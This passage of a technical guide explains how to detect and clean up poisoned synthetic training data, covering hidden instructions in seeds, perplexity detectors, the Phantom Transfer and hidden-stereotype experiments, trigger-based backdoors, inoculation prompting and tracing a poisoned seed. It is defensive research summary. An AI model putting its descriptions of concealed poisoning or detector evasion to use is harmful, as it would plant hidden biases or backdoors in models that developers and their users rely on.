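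Huang and colleagues tested this kind of screening on their safety-classifier pipeline. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, inspect each seed before expansion. The model wrongly flagged 3.8% of 300 clean seeds and missed 10.3% of the seeds with hidden instructions. It missed 24.1% of the seeds with the hardest of the seven kinds of hidden instruction they used.

If one of Self-Instruct's 175 seeds were poisoned in this way, a screen this accurate would catch it nine times in ten and would also flag about seven clean seeds. Someone could read all the flagged seeds in a quarter of an hour. In a set of 88,334 seeds, the screen would flag about 3,400 clean ones. False alarms might be rarer in an ordinary pipeline, because the clean seeds in this test were themselves attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers.

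Deleting a flagged seed is safer than cleaning it. When Huang and colleagues tried to cut out the hidden instructions, 35% of the correctly flagged seeds ended up empty and 56% still contained some of the injected text.

They also tried Meta SecAlign 70B, a generator that resists hidden instructions. Their attack had made the classifier flag 98% of harmless legal questions, but with this generator the classifier flagged none. But the attack used fixed, handwritten instructions, and Huang and colleagues point to other work in which adaptive attackers got past SecAlign.

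Both defences look for commands. A seed that praises a brand contains no command, so it may pass the screen and the generator may imitate it. Human reviewers have to catch those seeds, for example by asking why an answer about picnic food names a product.

### Limiting the use of each seed

A developer can work out a limit from c, the chance that one poisoned demonstration marks a new task. If the marker test gives c = 0.1 and the developer will accept at most 50 infected samples from any one seed, no seed should appear in more than 500 prompts. (Fifty is an example and may not be a safe dose.)

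Alpaca's 175 seeds each appeared in about 890 prompts. To keep each seed under 500 prompts with the same number of samples, the project would have needed 312 seeds. The extra work of imposing a limit is therefore mostly writing and reviewing more seeds.

An attacker can get around a per-seed limit by submitting many seeds, so the developer should also set a limit for each contributor, account or website. If generated samples are reused in prompts, they need a limit too, because a seed can keep spreading through its copies.

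### Keeping lineage records

The program should write the lineage record as it generates each sample, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it afterwards. A useful record contains:

- the sample's identifier and the date
- every seed and every earlier sample that the prompt contained
- the versions of the generator, the instructions and the filters
- the training runs that later used the sample

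At 300 bytes per entry, the records for a million samples take up about 300 megabytes.

### Writing the responses again

If the developer trusts the queries but not the responses, a second generator can answer the same queries from scratch. It should come from a different developer than the first generator and, as far as anyone can tell, have different training data.

A payload in the queries would still reach the student. In a pipeline like Self-Instruct, the developer should also remove the seeds' original answers from the demonstrations and have the second generator write new ones.

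### A detector for inserted sentences

Liang and colleagues built a detector for the Virus Infection Attack. One inserted sentence hardly changes the average perplexity of a long answer, so their detector looks for short stretches of high-perplexity text.

1. A language model reads the sample and scores how surprising each token is, given the text before it.
2. The program averages the scores over a window of three tokens and moves the window along the text.
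3. If the average exceeds a fixed threshold anywhere, the program flags the sample.

A remark about a politician in the middle of a travel itinerary should cause such a burst. Liang and colleagues also tried windows of five and seven tokens. The last column shows the concealed version, in which the model-written shell surrounds the payload.

| Window | Clean samples flagged | Random insertion caught | Insertion after a chosen phrase caught | Concealed insertion caught |
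|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 13.6% | 87.2% | 45.6% | 29.2% |
| 5 tokens | 14.0% | 72.4% | 42.8% | 30.0% |
| 7 tokens | 4.8% | 40.8% | 19.6% | 11.6% |

A detector's recall is the share of poisoned samples it catches, and its precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned. For the three-token window, the paper reports precision of 86.5% for random insertion and 68.2% for the concealed version. Both figures are consistent with a test using equal numbers of clean and poisoned samples, which is a far higher share of poison than a developer should expect.

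If r is the poisoned share of the data, then

precision = r × recall / (r × recall + (1 − r) × false positive rate).

At 2% poison, the rate Liang and colleagues used in their attacks, this gives

- random insertion: 0.02 × 0.872 / (0.02 × 0.872 + 0.98 × 0.136) = 11.6%
- concealed insertion: 0.02 × 0.292 / (0.02 × 0.292 + 0.98 × 0.136) = 4.2%.

At a 2% poisoning rate, a dataset of 5,000 samples would contain 100 poisoned ones. The detector would flag about 666 clean samples, along with 87 of the poisoned ones if the attacker inserted the poison at random, or only 29 if the attacker concealed it. Deleting every flagged sample would cut randomly inserted poison from 2% to 0.3% of the data, but concealed poison only to 1.6%. The seven-token window raises fewer false alarms but also catches less poison, so its precision for concealed poison is only slightly higher, at 4.7% compared with about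 4.2%.

The paper's 86.8% accuracy for random insertion is also a poor measure of detection, because when 2% of the data is poisoned, a program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate.

All the percentages in the results are multiples of 0.4, which suggests 250 samples of each kind. The recall of 29.2% would then have a margin of error of about six points. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the detector is ineffective against the concealed version. But concealment also lowered the infection rate for two of their three payloads.

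The detector was tested on samples the attacker had altered, not on samples written by a poisoned generator. If 60% of a synthetic dataset were infected and recall stayed at 29.2%, about 76% of the flagged samples would be infected. At that infection rate, counting recurring phrases should find the payload more easily.

### Harmless-looking text that carries a preference

Screening by perplexity scores, phrase counts or human readers works only if the payload appears in the text. In two experiments from 2026, student models acquired a trait from text that did not contain the payload, much as in subliminal learning.

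In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt to tell a generator to love a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and had it answer Alpaca's instructions as briefly as possible. They then removed every sample that matched any of about 100 text patterns related to the target. They had GPT-5.1-mini, an OpenAI model, rate each remaining sample three times for positive feeling towards the target, and discarded any sample that received a rating above zero.

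The remaining samples looked like a dataset for teaching short answers. One sample converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 Fahrenheit. Student models trained on these samples often named the target when asked for their favourite religion, leader or country, while those trained on clean short answers almost never did.

Draganov and colleagues then gave the defender unrealistic advantages. In one test, they gave the judge model the target, the method and examples of what to look for. In another, they used GPT-5.1-mini to paraphrase every response. The table shows how often student models named the target after training on data from Gemma-3, a Google model. For the control in the first column, the researchers removed 10% of the samples at random.

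| Student and target | Random removal | Informed judge | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

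Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which is fair for the judge but understates the effect of paraphrasing. Paraphrasing lowered the average from 57% to 39% for GPT-4.1 and from 60% to 33% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so small differences between them mean little.

The informed judge flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned samples. The rate was low partly because the attackers had already used the same model to remove samples it flagged as suspicious. More importantly, removing further samples hardly weakened the effect.

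Four standard detectors that look for unusual clusters in numerical representations of the samples still left attack success rates of 30% to 82% in GPT-4.1 Mini. A classifier trained on real poisoned samples stopped the Stalin attack completely, but not the other three. The same word counts and judges had caught every sample of a conventional backdoor with a strange trigger word, so poor design alone does not explain their weaker results on these attacks.

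The attack does not work with every combination of models and target, despite the abstract's claim that the choice makes no difference. GPT-4.1 failed to produce an effective pro-Stalin dataset. With data from Gemma-3, the preference for Reagan reached 96% in the student Qwen3-14B but only 6% in Gemma-4-12B.

Clean data seems to defend better against this attack than against a backdoor with a rare trigger. In the main experiments, every sample was poisoned. A dataset of 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended prompts made the student name Catholicism more than half the time. In a companion post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues report that an even mix of such answers and clean ones had no effect. A reader commenting on the post attributes this to the clean answers acting as counterexamples, as they may for the Virus Infection Attack.

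Nobody knows exactly what carries the preference. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn common links between subjects and styles of writing, so a slight British flavour across thousands of answers adds up. In one sample the judge caught, a sympathy message addresses the reader as "love". But when they used a different method to make a generator favour the target, the samples were openly biased yet affected student models less.

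### Hidden stereotypes and a score for finding them

*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, published in August 2026, describes the second experiment. The researchers first fine-tuned a generator on about 6,000 examples of dangerous advice on extreme sports, which weakened its safety training. They then gave it a system prompt that stated a stereotype as fact and had it write stories, code and solutions to math problems. A keyword filter and a judge model removed any sample that referred to the targeted group.

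The student models answered questions that could not be settled from the information given, so picking a group instead of "unknown" counted as an error. The bias score combines how often a model gets these questions wrong with how strongly its errors follow the stereotype.

| Student | Rise after training on stories | Rise after training on code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.2 | 15.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.5 | 2.5 |
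| OLMo-2-7B | 16.4 | 5.5 |

These figures average four stereotypes and use each student's highest score during training, so they overstate the typical effect. For the religious stereotype in Llama, the score was up 46.3 points at its peak and 31.7 points after three epochs. Mathematics had almost no effect, probably because correct solutions leave little room for variation.

According to the paper, the students' general abilities hardly changed, which would mean an ordinary performance check can't detect the attack. However, the supporting table may have a units error. It lists changes of 0.04 percentage points on a coding test with fewer than 1,000 problems, even though a single problem is worth at least 0.1 points. If the figures are fractions rather than percentage points, the Llama student lost 12 points on one reasoning test and 9 on a mathematics test, which a developer might well notice.

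The researchers also propose a way to screen a dataset for a suspected bias. It relies on log-linearity, an approximate property of language models. This property implies that samples written under an instruction become more likely, on average, when a model receives that instruction again.

1. Write the suspected bias as a sentence.
2. For each sample, calculate w = log P(response | query, sentence) − log P(response | query). A positive w means that the sentence makes the response more likely.
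3. Average w over the dataset.
4. Repeat with 20 control sentences that have the same structure but a neutral meaning, such as a statement about volcanoes in place of one about a religious group.
5. Calculate z = (average for the suspected bias − mean of the control averages) / standard deviation of the control averages. Flag the dataset if z is above 3.

Suppose the suspected bias averages 0.030, and the controls average 0.012 with a standard deviation of 0.005. Then z is 3.6, and the developer should investigate.

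The score flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It flagged all six datasets with the religious stereotype but only one of six with the gender stereotype. With just 12 neutral datasets, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22%.

Its main weakness is that the developer has to guess the bias first. The scoring model also has to be the one that wrote the data, because a model from another family gave high scores to neutral data too. A developer who downloads a dataset of unknown origin may not be able to meet that condition.

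### How these attacks differ from poisoned seeds

In both experiments, the generator's trait came from its system prompt and, in the stereotype experiment, also from its training. The seeds were ordinary, so the experiments more closely resemble an attack by someone who controls the generator's instructions than one by someone who edits a seed.

One edited seed should not by itself make a clean generator express a preference in every sample. A hidden instruction in the seed could, but only in samples whose prompts include that seed, which is 1.7% of them in a pipeline like Alpaca. In one of the Phantom Transfer tests, the effect disappeared when half the data was clean, so a 1.7% share would probably have no effect. No one appears to have tested this.

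Two results suggest that replacing responses with new ones from a clean generator would remove a hidden trait that paraphrasing leaves in place, because paraphrasing keeps the content of the old response. In Draganov and colleagues' clean control, a generator without the preference answered the same prompts, and students trained on its responses almost never named the target. In the stereotype experiment, stories from a generator with intact safety training lowered the bias score by 3.4 points on average.

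Reading samples can also fail because poisoned text need not contain what it teaches. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) used optimisation to craft pretraining text that taught a model a secret answer to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data and less than 0.005% of the tokens were poisoned. A dataset's owner could use the same method to check whether someone trained a model on their data. It is unknown whether such text would still work after a generator had rewritten it.

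### Testing the student

Asking a student model simple questions sometimes reveals poisoning that inspecting its training data does not. When Draganov and colleagues asked students about their favourite things, a judge model flagged every test of a student with a plain preference for Reagan. It also flagged 30% of tests of the clean student, so a tester needs a clean student for comparison. Petri, a program in which one model questions another, barely distinguished the poisoned students from the clean one.

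Direct questions were much less effective on backdoored students, which favoured Catholicism only when a prompt mentioned Reagan. A tester can improve the odds of finding a backdoor by writing prompts about the subjects of the least trusted seeds, such as picnics if a stranger wrote the seeds on picnics.

### Inoculation prompting

A developer who suspects poison but can't find it can also change how the student trains. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) use a system prompt in the training samples to ask for the unwanted behaviour, then leave the prompt out when they use the model. They propose that the prompt makes the behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it in general.

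In the simplest test of the method, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. Trained with a system prompt saying it always speaks Spanish, GPT-4.1 learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. It used capitals less reliably than when trained without the prompt, so the method can weaken behaviour that the developer wants to keep.

For a backdoor test, researchers mixed 6,000 samples of insecure code, whose prompts contained a trigger, with 6,000 samples of secure code. Without a defence, the trigger made the trained model give harmful answers. The researchers largely prevented this by adding a system prompt to every sample. The prompt described a model that behaves badly or unusually after an unusual token. It didn't name the trigger, and the researchers didn't need to know which samples were poisoned. Prompts that described bad or unusual behaviour without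 mentioning a trigger were much less effective.

The developer therefore needs a roughly correct idea of the backdoor. A prompt about an unusual token may not help if the trigger is an ordinary word such as "picnic". Half the samples in the test were poisoned, and it is unclear how well the method works when only 1% are.

The evidence that inoculation works against hidden traits is weaker. The abstract lists subliminal learning among the problems that inoculation reduces, but the main text describes only "signs of life". Tan and colleagues also found that some system prompts could still bring out bad behaviour in models inoculated against the broader effects of training on insecure code. Inoculation leaves the poison in the dataset, so it is best used as an extra precaution when the developer can't identify the samples to delete.

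### Tracing a sample to its seed

Suppose the recipe assistant has 200 seeds and 40,000 generated samples. Each prompt contained three seeds and one earlier sample, all chosen at random. A phrase count finds Tindle mustard in 67 samples, and the developer looks them up in the lineage record. Here are five of the entries, with an added column showing the phrase count result.

| Sample | Seeds in the prompt | Earlier sample in the prompt | Mentions the mustard |
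|---|---|---|---|
| 412 | 17, 88, 131 | 97 | Yes |
| 7903 | 17, 42, 160 | 2388 | Yes |
| 9120 | 17, 64, 102 | 5021 | No |
| 21566 | 5, 73, 119 | 412 | Yes |
| 30118 | 9, 56, 140 | 21566 | Yes |

Sample 412 could have picked up the mustard brand from any of the three seeds in its prompt. To find out which, the developer counts how many of each seed's samples mention the brand. Each seed was in the prompt for about 600 samples. Sixty of seed 17's samples mention the brand. A typical seed has about one that does, usually because seed 17 was in the same prompt. The developer opens seed 17 and finds the brand in its answer.

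The other seven infected samples came from prompts without seed 17, so a search for that seed alone would have missed them. The brand in sample 21566 came from sample 412, and the brand in sample 30118 came from sample 21566.

If no seed had stood out, the more likely source would have been the generator or its instructions. The developer could have checked by running the same prompts through another generator.

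Seed 17's descendants are the samples whose prompts contained it, the samples whose prompts contained one of those, and so on. If every sample after the first ten had an earlier sample in its prompt, seed 17 would have about 5,200 descendants on average, or 13% of the dataset. Most never mention the brand, but they are all worth deleting because a phrase count misses payloads that the generator reworded. At Self-Instruct's cost per instruction, replacing them would cost about $60.

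Deleting every descendant isn't always practical. A seed in Alpaca has only about 890 descendants, but Self-Instruct reuses generated tasks, so by the end of its run about 99% of tasks would descend from any given seed. The developer would have to start again or compromise, such as by deleting only the seed's direct descendants and everything that descends from a visibly infected sample. This could leave reworded copies of the poison behind.

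### Cleaning up

1. Stop the pipeline and save copies of the seeds, samples, records and models. Later steps will destroy evidence.
2. Confirm the source by generating 1,000 samples with the suspect seed and 1,000 without it, as in the marker test. If the payload appears equally often in both, keep looking.
3. Remove the seed, and set aside everything else from the same contributor or website until someone has reviewed it.
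4. Delete the seed's descendants from every dataset that contains them. If the dataset is public, tell the people who use it.
5. Generate replacements with a generator that passes the tests. Include normal samples on the payload's subject to counter any remaining poison.
6. Screen the whole dataset again. If none of 5,200 replacements contains the payload, the true rate could still be about 0.06%.
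7. Retrain or repair every student that trained on the deleted samples, then test it with and without the suspected trigger.

Retraining means taking the last model trained before the poisoned data was introduced and training it on the cleaned dataset. For a student fine-tuned on tens of thousands of samples, this usually takes little enough compute to be the default. The developer should also check that the starting model is clean, because a poisoned one would bring the problem back.

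Repair means training the existing student further. It makes sense mainly when the poison entered during pretraining and retraining from scratch would be very expensive. It works best when the developer knows both the trigger and the payload. If the trigger is unknown, a clean test result doesn't show that the repair worked, since backdoors can survive later training on unrelated data.

A repaired student model shouldn't generate training data for other models until it passes the infection tests for generators. Any data it generated before the repair also comes from the poisoned seed, so the developer has to trace and delete it.
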